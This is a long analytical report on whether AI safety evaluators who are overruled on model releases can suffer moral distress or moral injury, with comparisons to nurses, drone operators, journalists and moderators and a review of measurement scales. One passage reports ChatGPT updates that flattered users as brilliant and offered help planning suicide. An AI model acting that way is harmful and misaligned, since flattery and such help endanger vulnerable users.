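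Bengio's letter, published on 8 October 2026, urged researchers who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies. He said he was not judging those who stayed, and conceded there were "real reasons to continue", above all access to information and resources. But he thought the companies' safety work was doing too little to slow a dangerous race. He pointed readers to LawZero, a non-profit he had founded to build safer AI, and said Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He was also recruiting, and wrote that LawZero and similar organisations lacked time and "people like you".

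The replacement argument is weaker against Bengio's appeal than against a single resignation, because a company that can replace one evaluator fairly easily would struggle to replace fifty at once. But a partial response could make matters worse: if only the most worried employees left, those who remained would raise fewer objections.

Carlsmith makes a fuller case for staying. He argues that safety staff can help AI companies study their most advanced models, publish evidence of danger, set industry standards and support regulation. He accepts that employees by default strengthen whatever their institution is doing, good or bad, but thinks that the right kind of work can outweigh this. He also concedes that safety-minded recruits may lead the public to trust a company too much. One reader commented that his post read like "a full justification for not working at Anthropic".

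Benton's move to METR suggests a way out of the dilemma, because METR does safety work without building the most advanced models. Such a move may not suit a researcher who needs daily access to those models. Some people stay but openly agree with those who leave. Nolan reports that key Anthropic staff did this after Coxon resigned.

An employee who accepts the replacement argument stays because they think staying is right. Nobody is preventing them from acting on that judgement, so Jameton's definition does not cover their distress about the choice. In 1993, however, Jameton wrote that nurses who know the right course but meet an obstacle face a "second-order" dilemma about what to do next. Whether to resign is such a dilemma. It can begin with moral distress in the narrow sense, when leaders overrule an objection to a release, and continue long after the release.

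### Where competition belongs

Brown and Solbakk distinguish three kinds of constraint:

- **Institutional constraints** include hierarchies, policies, and shortages of staff or time.
- **Internal constraints** are weaknesses in the person, such as self-doubt, a need for approval or a lack of courage.
- **Human constraints** come from the limits that everyone has. A doctor cannot foresee every complication or undo a death.

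Competition between AI companies is hard to place in this scheme. When leaders refuse a longer test because a rival is about to launch, the pressure comes from outside the company and constrains them too. Benton thinks competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that chief executives themselves called for a slowdown in September 2026.

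Companies can end up racing even if all of them would rather slow down. Suppose two companies both prefer a slow race to a fast one, but each fears above all being the only one to slow down. Unless they can trust each other, both will go fast. An agreement to restrain themselves could solve the problem, but Benton warns that it might break current antitrust law. Carlsmith adds that some competitors seem determined to go ahead whatever anyone else does.

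Competition is not a human constraint, since laws or treaties could limit the race. It resembles austerity in British hospitals. Morley and colleagues describe government spending cuts that left wards with too few nurses, who had to ration their time and keep some patients sedated for longer than necessary. They classify the nurses' distress as distress from constraint, although the cause lay outside the hospital, and call the problem avoidable because nothing in the nature of nursing made it necessary. Writers who keep to Jameton's approach have added cost-cutting and legal liability to his list of institutional constraints. Competition can be added to the list if "institutional" covers the whole system in which people work as well as their employer.

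Leaders could then have moral distress too. Brown and Solbakk's review includes a 2017 study of moral distress among chief nursing officers. A chief executive may sincerely believe that the industry must slow down and that stopping alone would only help a worse competitor. Bengio accepts that shareholders, profit and the race constrain chief executives, but he rejects the race as a justification and insists that they have a choice. Chief executives also have more control over the race than their employees do, because every model they launch puts pressure on their competitors.

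Competition may explain why a company builds a more powerful model at all, but it is seldom the reason for testing the model for one week instead of two. An evaluator who objects to the schedule is therefore objecting to a decision by the company's own leaders. No single company can deliver what an evaluator wants if they think that nobody should build such models. Coxon told *Time*, in a passage that Bengio quotes, that there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among staff who accepted the race and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Brown and Solbakk imagine a nurse telling colleagues who face a pure dilemma that she at least has someone to blame. Staff who blame only the race are more like those colleagues than like the nurse.

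### Four versions of the evaluator

Suppose the evaluator argued for a longer test, lost, and is distressed about it. The evaluator may be certain that the release is wrong, or unable to decide whether it is. A visa may tie the evaluator to the job, or the evaluator may be free to leave, with savings and an offer from a non-profit.

The narrow definition clearly covers the evaluator who is certain and not free to resign. This person cannot stop the release, and cannot refuse to work on it without risking the right to stay in the country. Fourie's definition, Brown and Solbakk's, and Morley and colleagues' also cover this case. Campbell, Ulrich and Grady's covers it only if the evaluator feels guilt or another bad feeling about their own part.

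If the evaluator is certain but free to resign, the narrow definition still covers distress about the release, because resigning would not stop it. It does not cover distress about taking part, which the evaluator could end by accepting the other job. Definitions that include internal constraints would cover someone who stays for lack of courage. Fourie's and Morley and colleagues' definitions would also cover someone torn over whether a successor would be worse.

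Jameton's definition excludes the unsure evaluator whose visa makes it hard to leave, because this evaluator has not concluded that leaving, or stopping the release, is right. Morley and colleagues explicitly include this person. Fourie's definition probably does too, since she mentions uncertainty as a cause of distress. Campbell and colleagues would include the evaluator if they feel guilty about being involved in something that seems morally undesirable, even if it may be justified. Brown and Solbakk would include the evaluator only if they feel forced to choose between actions that might each be a serious wrong.

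The same broader definitions can cover an evaluator who is unsure and free to resign, because none of them requires a person to be trapped in the job. The non-profit's offer gives the evaluator another option, but accepting it may seem like another possible mistake if the evaluator fears being replaced by someone worse. This case is the furthest from that of Jameton's nurses. The evaluator may be suffering just as much as they did, but the company may have done nothing wrong.

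## Does it require a direct act of harm?

An evaluator who is certain that a release is wrong but cannot resign may not have hurt anyone. Research on moral injury began with people who had killed or had watched others kill. If moral injury requires a victim, most safety staff cannot have it yet, because the catastrophes they try to prevent have not happened.

The four clauses in Litz and colleagues' definition (perpetrating, failing to prevent, witnessing and learning about a transgression) set no limit on distance and don't mention harm at all, so the definition can extend a long way from the battlefield:

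| Case | Clause of the definition | The victim |
|---|---|---|
| A soldier kills someone in combat | Perpetrating | Someone the soldier may see die |
| A drone operator fires from a distant base | Perpetrating (witnessing, for a colleague who only watches) | A figure on a screen |
| A nurse or doctor cannot save a patient | Failing to prevent | A person in their care |
| A journalist or content moderator sees suffering | Witnessing | Strangers, in person or on a screen |
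| An employee works on a product that has hurt users | Perpetrating or failing to prevent (learning about, for those who find out later) | Users the employee has probably never met |
| An employee works on a product that might cause a catastrophe | Perpetrating, if imposing the risk is itself wrong | Nobody so far |

Besides falling under a clause of the definition, an act must violate the person's own moral beliefs. A clerk who stamps a form against their conscience meets this condition, but a soldier who kills an armed enemy and believes it was right does not.

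### Killing through a screen

Drone operators are a good test of whether distance protects people, because they can kill without being in danger. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, a study of Israeli operators, points out that they see dead bodies on their screens, sometimes several times during their service. They are psychologically involved in fighting that is physically far away, and this gap may leave them feeling stressed and helpless.

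The review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* concludes that PTSD is as common among drone operators as among some combat troops, and sometimes more common. It cites a large study of US Army operators in which 8.2% developed PTSD within 24 months, but it gives no margin of error, and "some combat troops" is a loose comparison. PTSD also differs from moral injury. But the review describes operators' guilt over killing remotely and over civilian deaths, which suggests that physical distance alone does not prevent moral injury.

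However, unlike an evaluator, a drone operator fires the weapon and often sees the result. The military staff most like evaluators may be those who approve targets that an AI system has recommended. Devitt (2022), a military AI researcher, argues that armed forces risk putting good people in impossible positions by making them approve a machine's assessment without the time or information to check it. If civilians die, the public will probably blame the operator and not the people who designed and bought the system.

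In Devitt's view, people deserve moral blame only if they understood the situation, could have intervened and were free to choose. An evaluator who was given one week to do six weeks of testing, and had no power over the launch, fails at least the second condition and probably part of the first. Devitt thinks operators could still suffer moral injury from being part of the larger system. The argument is theoretical and includes no data on how such operators feel, but it distinguishes feeling guilty from being to blame.

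### The pooled evidence from different occupations

In a hospital, the harm is often something that staff could not prevent. During a mass-casualty emergency, they may have to ration treatment that could save lives. According to *The role of measurement in moral injury care*, they can fully follow medical ethics and still feel that they have failed someone vulnerable. In a survey of 1,232 veterans, healthcare workers and first responders, 47.3% reported at least one potentially morally injurious event, but this figure doesn't show how many developed a moral injury.

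In *Occupational moral injury and mental health*, Williamson, Stevelink and Greenberg (2018) pooled 13 studies with 6,373 participants to see whether such events correlate with poor mental health. They left out studies of moral distress in doctors and nurses, which other reviews had covered. By convention, a correlation of 0.1 is small, 0.3 moderate and 0.5 large.

| Outcome | Studies | Pooled correlation (95% confidence interval) | Variation explained |
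|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD | 12 | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | 9.4% |
| Depression | 7 | 0.23 (0.11 to 0.37) | 5.2% |
| Suicidality | 4 | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) | 2.0% |

These associations are modest. Other factors accounted for over 90% of the variation in PTSD symptoms, and the correlations in individual studies ranged from 0.02 to 0.65. Twelve of the 13 studies took measurements at a single time, so people who were already unwell may have remembered more moral failures.

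Williamson and colleagues found no significant difference between military and civilian settings in the correlation with PTSD. This is their most relevant result for safety staff, because it gives some reason to think that moral injury can occur outside war. But only a few of the studies covered civilian workers, and most of those workers were still close to harm. They included police officers who had killed or seriously injured someone, teachers in El Salvador who had seen other staff cause students to suffer, and vets who had put down animals for reasons they disagreed with. Nobody in the meta-analysis did a job in which the harm was still only a possibility. All the studies of depression and suicidality used military samples.

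A later meta-analysis of 59 articles, *Moral injury and mental health*, also found significant relationships between moral injury and poor mental health. Because it started from the symptoms of moral injury, it can't show how closely someone must be involved in an event to develop them.

The evidence is mixed on whether people suffer more from their own acts or from other people's. In one of the military studies that Williamson and colleagues reviewed, anxiety was more strongly linked to perceived betrayal than to participants' own transgressions. The participants had just returned from Afghanistan, which may have kept the betrayal fresh in their minds. In *A Longitudinal Investigation of Moral Injury Appraisals Amongst Treatment-Seeking Refugees*, refugees who felt that others had violated their moral code had more symptoms at the start, but this feeling did not predict their later symptoms.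 The refugees' sense of having violated their own code seemed to matter more in the long run. If the same is true of safety staff, anger at a company's leaders might fade faster than guilt over having signed a misleading report.

### Journalists and content moderators

Journalists are the clearest example of people whose job is to witness harm. In late 2016 the psychiatrist Anthony Feinstein and Hannah Storm, the director of the International News Safety Institute, surveyed journalists who had covered the arrival of more than a million migrants in Europe. Nine news organisations supplied the names of 114 journalists, and 80 took part. INSI's *The Emotional Toll on Journalists Covering the Refugee Crisis* reports that the participants had few symptoms of PTSD or depression and were not drinking heavily.

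Almost two-thirds, however, were troubled by behaviour they had seen among colleagues, aid workers or local people and thought morally wrong. Most did not think they had behaved badly themselves, yet they reported moderate guilt. This matters for safety staff because it suggests that people can feel guilty about a situation they did not create and do not think they made worse.

The paper *Journalists covering the refugee and migration crisis are affected by moral injury* (2018) reported higher moral injury scores among journalists who worked alone, had a growing workload, lacked support from their organisation or had little control over the resources they needed. Guilt was more common among those who had stepped outside their role to help refugees. Helping a few people may have made it harder to see the rest as somebody else's responsibility, or the journalists who felt guiltiest may have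 been more likely to help. A single survey can't establish which. Yannis Behrakis, a Reuters photographer, described being unsure whether to put down his camera and help people out of the sea. He told himself that his pictures were his way of helping.

Safety staff are more like the journalists who put the camera down to help, because their employer pays them to intervene. But the journalists had seen people in danger. The study also had no comparison group of journalists covering other stories, and INSI calls the findings provisional.

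In *Oral and Posters, June 8*, a collection of conference abstracts, Backholm and Idaas describe a survey of 371 Norwegian journalists who worked during the 2011 terror attack in Oslo and on Utøya. They studied ethical dilemmas, such as whether to carry out a dubious order from the newsroom, as a possible risk factor for PTSD. A journalist who obeys such an order is a participant as well as a witness, much like an evaluator who signs a report under pressure.

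Content moderators also witness harm, usually on a screen. Skeadas and colleagues report that moderators employed in Kenya by the outsourcing company Sama to work for Meta and OpenAI filed lawsuits over PTSD, depression and anxiety after reviewing violent and sexual material. These are legal claims about a few workplaces, so they cannot establish how common the problem is, and disturbing images could cause all three conditions without any moral injury. Moral injury would be more plausible if, for example, a rule required a moderator to leave up a post that the moderator expected to get someone hurt. Skeadas and colleagues believe that moderators often have to carry out decisions they consider harmful, but accept that people closer to direct violence may have stronger symptoms. In a good study, researchers would ask moderators separately about what they saw and what they had to do.

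### The people who read ChatGPT conversations

Some abuse investigators at AI companies see disturbing material that their employer's product helped write. In 2026, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* described a tiny group that had to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up. One woman, whom the article calls Sarah, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. Social network moderators mostly read what users write to each other, but people who read ChatGPT conversations also see the chatbot's replies, some of which may have made things worse.

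Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a series of updates OpenAI released in 2025 that increased the use of ChatGPT. The chatbot began telling people that their ideas were brilliant, and offered to help them talk to spirits or plan a suicide. For some users the effects lasted weeks or months. At the time, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm, and its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. They would have learned of the harm only after it happened.

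Other staff had an earlier warning. According to The New York Times, OpenAI's safety researchers worked with a team at MIT to survey more than 4,000 users and follow 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more. OpenAI did not act on the researchers' idea of reminding users to take breaks until reports of severe effects emerged. If a researcher had pressed for the reminders and then read those reports, the "failing to prevent" clause would fit well, because the researcher had made a specific proposal and people were harmed, though nobody knows whether reminders would have helped them.

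In a later and more extreme case, OpenAI banned a user's account in June 2025 after its systems flagged possible violent activity, but did not tell the police. In February 2026, Canadian police alleged that the same person had killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports. Suppose an investigator had closed an account like this one, followed the company's rules on contacting the police, and then seen the name in the news. Closing the account was the right decision as far as it went, but the investigator would probably still go over it many times. Moral philosophers call this reaction agent-regret.

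### Regret without fault, and complicity

In "Moral Luck", the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any bystander, and in a different way, because he was the one who did it. Williams calls this agent-regret. Other people will tell the driver, rightly, that he isn't to blame, but they would find it strange if he believed them at once and felt nothing more. Williams allows that people can also feel agent-regret about actions they see themselves as participating in. The investigator could therefore feel it, as could employees who build or test a product that later hurts someone.

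Agent-regret is a normal response, and Williams does not treat it as a sign of damage. It could become moral injury if the person moved from "I did this" to "I am the kind of person who does this", a step that Litz and colleagues think leads to shame. The driver should be able to resist that thought, since he was not careless. Resisting it would be harder for someone who had known that the brakes were bad.

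Agent-regret does not explain how responsible one member is for a group's action. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden, in which thousands of airmen took part. The city would still have burned if any one of them had not taken part, so each could truthfully say that he made almost no difference. Kutz argues that each is still accountable for what they did together, because he intentionally took part in it. On this view, an employee cannot escape responsibility for a release by showing that it would have gone ahead anyway.

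But this argument fits evaluators awkwardly, because they join the project to make it safer. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree that depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly a person contributed, how central the contribution was, and how far the person shared the wrongdoer's purpose. An overruled evaluator usually knows a lot about the risk but doesn't share the aim of a hasty launch. The evaluator's contribution is central if the company cannot release the model without a signed safety report, and minor if the report is a formality.

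Lepora and Goodin discuss the aid agencies that worked in refugee camps after the Rwandan genocide. People who had organised the killings controlled much of the camps, so feeding the refugees also strengthened the killers. Lepora and Goodin think it can be right, on balance, to be complicit in a wrong because leaving would be worse, but they think the person is still complicit. An evaluator who stays might therefore still have something to regret, even if staying was the best available choice.

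### When the harm has not happened

All the cases above have a victim. Whether a person can be morally injured by an event that has not occurred depends partly on which event is meant. Dread of a future catastrophe is a kind of fear, but signing the report and releasing the model are events that have already happened. *Compromised Conscience*, a review of research on firefighters, paramedics and police officers, describes exposure to at least one potentially morally injurious event as a likely prerequisite for moral injury. An evaluator who believes that signing the report was wrong has experienced such an event, whatever the model later does.

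If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to feel guilty, so any moral injury over human extinction would have to occur beforehand. A definition that requires the harm to have already happened could never apply to the outcome that worries many safety staff most.

VanderWeele and colleagues quote an earlier consensus definition that is stricter about harm. Apart from cases of betrayal, it requires "inhumane acts which result in the pain, suffering or death of others", so it would exclude a release that has hurt nobody. Their own definition requires only persistent distress from an experience that threatens someone's sense of good and evil, or of the goodness of people or institutions. They would count a person who loses faith in God after witnessing an earthquake, so a troubled evaluator would easily qualify.

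The moral question is whether imposing a risk can be wrong in itself. Suppose someone points a revolver with one bullet at a sleeping stranger, spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, so the stranger is unharmed and never finds out. Almost everyone would say the stranger was wronged, because nobody is entitled to gamble with another person's life like that.

People impose risks on each other all the time. Every driver slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die, and most drivers do nothing wrong. Whether imposing a risk is wrong seems to depend on how large it is, whether the people who bear it also benefit, whether they agreed to it, and whether anyone took reasonable care. Driving is acceptable partly because there are speed limits and brake tests. A company that releases a powerful model after too little testing looks more like a driver who skipped the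 brake test. The company could reply that the public also stands to gain from the model, as people do from roads.

Devitt uses a standard account on which people are reckless if they foresee a harm and do nothing to prevent it. An evaluator who asked for six weeks of testing did try to prevent the harm, unlike one who noticed a warning sign and kept quiet.

Litz and colleagues define transgression by a person's own beliefs, so the same release might injure one employee and not another. One evaluator may believe it is wrong to impose even a tiny risk of extinction on people who have not agreed to it, while a colleague may think the risk is acceptable if the expected benefits are larger. If both help with the release, only the first violates a deeply held belief.

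The psychological objection to this argument is stronger than the moral one. People can judge a contribution to be wrong before it has hurt anyone, and act on that judgement. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, before anyone had built an atomic bomb, after learning that Germany had given up trying to make one. But this doesn't show that people who fail to act will be psychologically harmed. When Feinstein and Storm analysed PTSD and depression symptoms together in their survey of journalists, only guilt and intrusive memories predicted moral injury scores. A journalist can have intrusive memories of a drowned child, but an evaluator whose model has caused no known harm has nothing so vivid to remember and can go on hoping that the launch was safe.

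### One person's part in 800,000 expected deaths

The way people count harm matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose a release raises the chance that AI kills all eight billion people by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. On average, the release causes eight billion divided by 10,000, or 800,000, deaths, but it never actually causes that number. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000 it makes no difference to anyone's survival, and in the remaining case everybody dies. Suppose also that the evaluator is one of 200 employees who share the work.

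**Equal shares.** Dividing the total by 200 gives the evaluator 4,000 expected deaths. This is simple but produces strange results. If the company hired another 200 people for the same project, everyone's share would fall to 2,000, even though the public would be no safer. Derek Parfit argued against this way of counting in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If four people are enough to rescue 100 trapped miners, a fifth who joins them can claim a share of 20 lives without having saved anyone. This method also gives the chief executive and the most junior tester the same share.

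An evaluator's part in the harm can be measured by the difference they make. If they resign and an equally careful successor takes over, the risk stays the same, so their part is zero. If the successor is slightly worse and the added risk rises to 0.0101 percentage points, expected deaths rise from 800,000 to 808,000, so the evaluator prevents 8,000 expected deaths by staying. This replacement argument can turn apparent guilt into a reason for pride. But if all 200 employees are replaceable, each of them has a part of zero, and by this measure nobody is responsible for the 800,000 expected deaths.

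**Shared responsibility.** On Kutz's view, the evaluator is accountable for taking part in an action that causes 800,000 expected deaths. That figure describes what the group did together, so it shouldn't be divided among the 200 members or counted in full for each of them, which would give an absurd total of 160 million deaths. Lepora and Goodin would add that some members bear more responsibility than others, so an executive who set the launch date bears more than an evaluator who objected to it.

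Depending on the moral theory, the evaluator's part is therefore 4,000 expected deaths, none, minus 8,000, or a role in all 800,000. The risk itself is also uncertain, since nobody can measure a one in 10,000 chance of something that has never happened. If the true risk were ten times larger or smaller, an equal share would be 40,000 or 400 deaths. The benefits could matter as much. If the model also sped up research that saved a million lives, the release would on average save more people than it killed.

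These calculations probably affect how people argue more than how they feel. Someone who believes "anyone else would have done it" has the kind of external explanation that should protect them from shame, while someone who accepts Kutz's view does not. But few people can feel the difference between 400 deaths and 40,000, and one conversation with a suicidal user may well upset an employee more than either number.

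Some staff take such numbers seriously. Evan Hubinger's public estimate of the risk of extinction, more than 10% within a decade, comes to at least 800 million expected deaths, a thousand times as many as in the example. His estimate covers AI from every company, so no single release accounts for all of it. According to Nolan, he also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". People outside these companies hold such beliefs too. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. A person who holds these beliefs has a reason to ask whether their work is wrong, but Hubinger and Marks were describing the danger rather than any guilt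 about their work.

### The objection from concept creep

In a 2016 article, the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychology's concepts of harm, such as trauma, bullying and addiction, had spread to new kinds of experience and to milder ones. He calls this "concept creep", and it seems to be happening to moral injury too. Researchers have applied the term to refugees, as discussed in *Ethical and epistemological considerations in applying moral injury (MI) concepts*, to athletes in *Moral Injury in Elite Sport*, and to vets, shelter staff and others in *Moral injury in animal care workers*. *Prevalence of occupational moral injury and post-traumatic embitterment disorder* (Brennan, Roberts and Cole, 2024) describes both conditions as distress caused by exposure to injustice at work, which is broad enough that most people who have had a bad manager could claim some of it.

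If a term covers every regret, clinicians cannot use it to decide who needs help. A Marine who shot a man carrying a baby and an engineer with second thoughts about a launch date would both have moral injury. Such a broad term might also teach people to see a healthy pang of conscience as damage, and it could make the people most in need harder to find. *Moral injury is independently associated with suicidal ideation and suicide attempt* (Griffin, Maguen and colleagues, 2025) links the condition to suicide risk in high-stress service jobs, so clinicians have good reason to want a term that picks out those at risk.

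The best reply is that a concept can spread to new occupations without covering milder cases, provided the injury still has to be lasting and serious. PTSD works this way, in that many people live through a trauma but only some develop the disorder. Similarly, an evaluator's signature could count as a potentially morally injurious event, but the evaluator would have moral injury only if lasting shame or loss of trust followed.

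Keeping the concept of moral injury narrow can also mean missing people who are troubled. An employer who checked the journalists in Feinstein and Storm's survey only for PTSD and depression would have concluded that they were fine. Their answers to the questions about moral injury showed that many of them were troubled, and by what. A critic could reply that the researchers could have used an ordinary word and asked about guilt. That is fair for mild cases, but less convincing when guilt has cut a person off from friends and work for years, because a clinician then needs to know what the guilt is about.

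If this reply is right, staff whose work has only created a risk could in principle suffer moral injury. No study has yet been published of evaluators who suffered lasting harm of this kind after a release that hurt no one. An evaluator who wishes they had refused to sign, but still sees their friends and trusts their colleagues, feels ordinary regret rather than moral injury.

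## Can existing scales measure it in safety staff?

A questionnaire might help distinguish moral injury from regret alone. Researchers have written several for moral distress and several for moral injury, and have tested them mostly on nurses, doctors, soldiers and emergency workers. Many of the questions would make sense to safety staff, but the published averages and cutoffs come from other jobs, so they cannot show whether an evaluator's score is high.

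Exposure scales measure events, such as acting against one's conscience, while outcome scales measure the symptoms that follow, such as shame or loss of trust. Some well-known scales mix the two, which makes their total scores hard to interpret.

### Scales for moral distress

In 2001 the nursing researcher Mary Corley and her colleagues published the Moral Distress Scale, a list of 32 situations that might distress intensive care nurses. Hamric and colleagues later cut the scale to 21 items, according to *Linguistic and psychometric validation of a German version*. *The Swedish translation and cultural adaptation of the Measure of Moral Distress* explains that their 2012 revision had six parallel versions for different professions.

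The current successor is the Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals, from 2019. Epstein, Whitehead and colleagues developed it in *Enhancing Understanding of Moral Distress* by pooling data from 22 earlier studies and examining 301 items that respondents had added. It has 27 items. The 11 new ones cover problems in teams and whole organisations, which the older scale largely missed and which matter most for safety staff.

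*Moral Distress and Intention to Leave Current Position Among Registered Dietitians* explains the scoring. People rate each situation from 0 to 4 twice, once for how often it happens and once for how much it distresses them. Multiplying the two ratings gives each situation a score from 0 to 16, and the total runs from 0 to 432.

Among 653 staff at two American medical centres, nurses scored 112.3 on average and physicians 96.3. Staff considering leaving their jobs averaged 168.4, compared with 94.3 for those who were not. These group averages don't show what score would indicate a problem for an individual. *Prevalence and Risk Factors of Moral Distress Among Surgeons* notes that researchers have no agreed benchmark for a high or low score.

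The Moral Distress Thermometer, by Lucia Wocial and Michael Weaver, is much shorter, with only one rating from 0 to 10. *Student nurses experiences of moral distress* (Timmins, 2024) lists two American studies in which nursing students averaged 3.12 and 3.67. Safety staff could fill in the thermometer after every release, which would help test the crescendo effect. But a single number cannot show whether an evaluator who answers 8 is thinking of an overruled objection or of human extinction.

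### Three items for the evaluator

*Characterizing Moral Injury and Distress in US Military Surgeons* gives the wording of several items from the 2019 measure. One is about being unable to provide the best care because administrators want to save money, and another is about a lack of resources, equipment or beds. Both are easy to adapt for an evaluator.

A third item could come from research on managers. Ahokas, Silén and colleagues (2025), in *Care leaders’ moral distress in older adult care*, reviewed six studies, one of which linked managers' moral distress to passing on information from their organisation that they did not support. An evaluator who has to present a misleading safety assessment is in much the same position. The evaluator from the invented case might answer as follows:

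| Adapted item | Frequency | Distress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could not test a model properly because management wanted to launch it | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| A lack of computing power compromised my tests | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| I had to present a safety assessment that I did not believe | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total (out of 48)** | | | **17** |

The misleading assessment troubles the evaluator most, yet it adds no more to the total than a routine shortage of computing power. An event with a frequency rating of 1 can never score above 4 out of 16, however distressing it was. Multiplying frequency by distress therefore works better for the steady pressure that Jameton's nurses described than for a single grave act. Researchers could partly solve this by reporting each person's highest distress rating alongside the total.

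The original form would create a worse problem, because a low total can mean that the questions do not fit the job. If only three of its 27 items applied to an evaluator, the highest possible ratings on all three would give a score of 48, less than half the average for nurses. The military surgeons' answers show a milder form of this problem. They scored lowest on items such as lawsuits and difficult relatives, which may not arise in a combat zone.

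### Scales for moral injury

The Moral Injury Events Scale has nine statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). *Psychometric Evaluation of the Moral Injury Events Scale* (Nash, Marino Carper and colleagues, 2013) tested it on two groups of US Marines after combat deployments. Six statements concern wrongs by the Marines themselves or by others. The remaining three concern betrayal by leaders, by fellow service members and by people outside the military, so the scale covers both Shay's idea of moral injury and the one Litz and his colleagues proposed in 2009.

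Scores on this scale had almost no correlation with combat experience (0.08). This is mildly encouraging for using it in offices, because it suggests the scale does not simply measure danger. But researchers disagree about its structure. Nash and colleagues grouped people's own wrongs with other people's, while *Examining the Factor Structure of the Moral Injury Events Scale* describes a later study that separated them. Separating them would be useful for safety staff, because an evaluator may be furious about what management did but have no regrets about their own part.

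Litz, Plouffe and colleagues (2022) developed the Moral Injury Outcome Scale to measure symptoms. In *Defining and Assessing the Syndrome of Moral Injury*, they criticised earlier outcome scales for relying on experts' opinions and recycled questions. They first interviewed 72 serving or former members of the armed forces, 64 clinicians and 12 chaplains about how morally injurious events had changed people's lives. They then drafted about 300 items and kept 14. Respondents think of their worst and most distressing event, then rate each statement from 0 to 4 for the past month. Seven statements measure shame and seven measure loss of trust, roughly the harms that Litz and Shay respectively emphasised.

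The symptom scale for health professionals was adapted from a military questionnaire. In *Identifying Moral Injury in Healthcare Professionals* (2020), Mantri, Lawson and colleagues tested its ten statements on 181 staff at Duke University's hospitals and clinics, most of them physicians, just before the COVID-19 pandemic. The statements, each rated from 1 to 10, cover guilt, shame and betrayal, but also religious faith.

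The Moral Injury and Distress Scale measures exposure and outcome separately. Respondents first answer six questions about what they did, failed to do or witnessed, and how much it bothered them. Those who report such an event then answer 18 questions about its effects. *The Moral Injury and Distress Scale* (2024) surveyed 1,232 veterans, healthcare workers and first responders, 75% of whom reported at least one potentially morally injurious event. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* gives 47.3% for a survey of the same number of people from the same three groups. If both figures come from the same data, the share of people exposed depends heavily on how researchers count them.

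The Occupational Moral Injury Scale's name suggests it may suit office workers better, but researchers would need to validate it too with safety staff before relying on their scores.

The table compares the main scales. Reliability here means Cronbach's alpha, which shows how consistently people answer a scale's items. Alpha usually lies between 0 and 1, and researchers generally accept 0.70 or more. A high alpha does not show that a scale measures what it is meant to measure.

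| Scale | Items and range | Tested on | Reliability | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals (2019) | 27 items, 0–432 | 653 hospital staff | 0.94 in a version for military nurses | None |
| Moral Distress Thermometer | 1 item, 0–10 | Nurses | Does not apply to one item | None |
| Moral Injury Events Scale (2013) | 9 items, 9–54 | 533 and 506 US Marines | 0.90 | None |
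| Symptom scale for health professionals (2020) | 10 items, 10–100 | 181 US health professionals | 0.75 | 36 |
| Moral Injury Outcome Scale (2022) | 14 items, 0–56 | About 1,500 current or former military personnel in four countries | 0.85–0.90 | None agreed; 37 is provisional |
| Moral Injury and Distress Scale (2024) | 18 symptom items, 0–72 | 1,232 veterans, healthcare workers and first responders | 0.95 | 27 |

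### What a total or a cutoff can hide

Despite its name, the Events Scale mixes exposure with outcome. *Impact and Risk of Moral Injury Among Deployed Veterans* quotes two of its items: "I saw things that were morally wrong" and "I am troubled by having witnessed others' immoral acts." An evaluator who strongly agrees with the first and strongly disagrees with the second scores 6 and 1. A colleague who is less sure that anything wrong happened but more troubled by it might score 3 and 4. Both total 7, so their totals don't show that the colleague is more distressed.

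The scale also has no cutoff, so the same study of veterans classed the top quarter of its sample as "high". That method classes about a quarter of any group as having high moral injury, even a contented one.

The symptom scale for health professionals has a weak cutoff. Mantri and colleagues set it at 36 to find people whose symptoms seriously disrupted their lives, but the average participant scored 36.8. Someone who mildly disagreed with every sign of moral injury could also reach the cutoff, since ten ratings of 4 add up to 40.

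The cutoff identified 36 of the 43 participants with significant impairment, or 84%. The paper reports its specificity, the share of unimpaired people who score below the cutoff, as 93%, but the correct figure from its own counts is 64% (87 of 137). If 20 of 200 safety staff were impaired and the scale worked as it did at Duke, it would flag about 17 of them and about 66 unimpaired people, so only about one in five positive results would be right.

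Translated versions have very different cutoffs. *The psychometric properties of the Persian version* lists 28.5 for the German version, 36.5 for the Persian, 46 for the Turkish and 50 for the Chinese. Vlckova, Janouskova and Bankovska-Motlova (2025), in *Psychometric properties of the Czech moral injury symptom scale*, chose 42, and the Czech version's reliability was only 0.62. If the cutoff varies this much between hospitals in different countries, it could easily vary as much between a hospital and an AI company.

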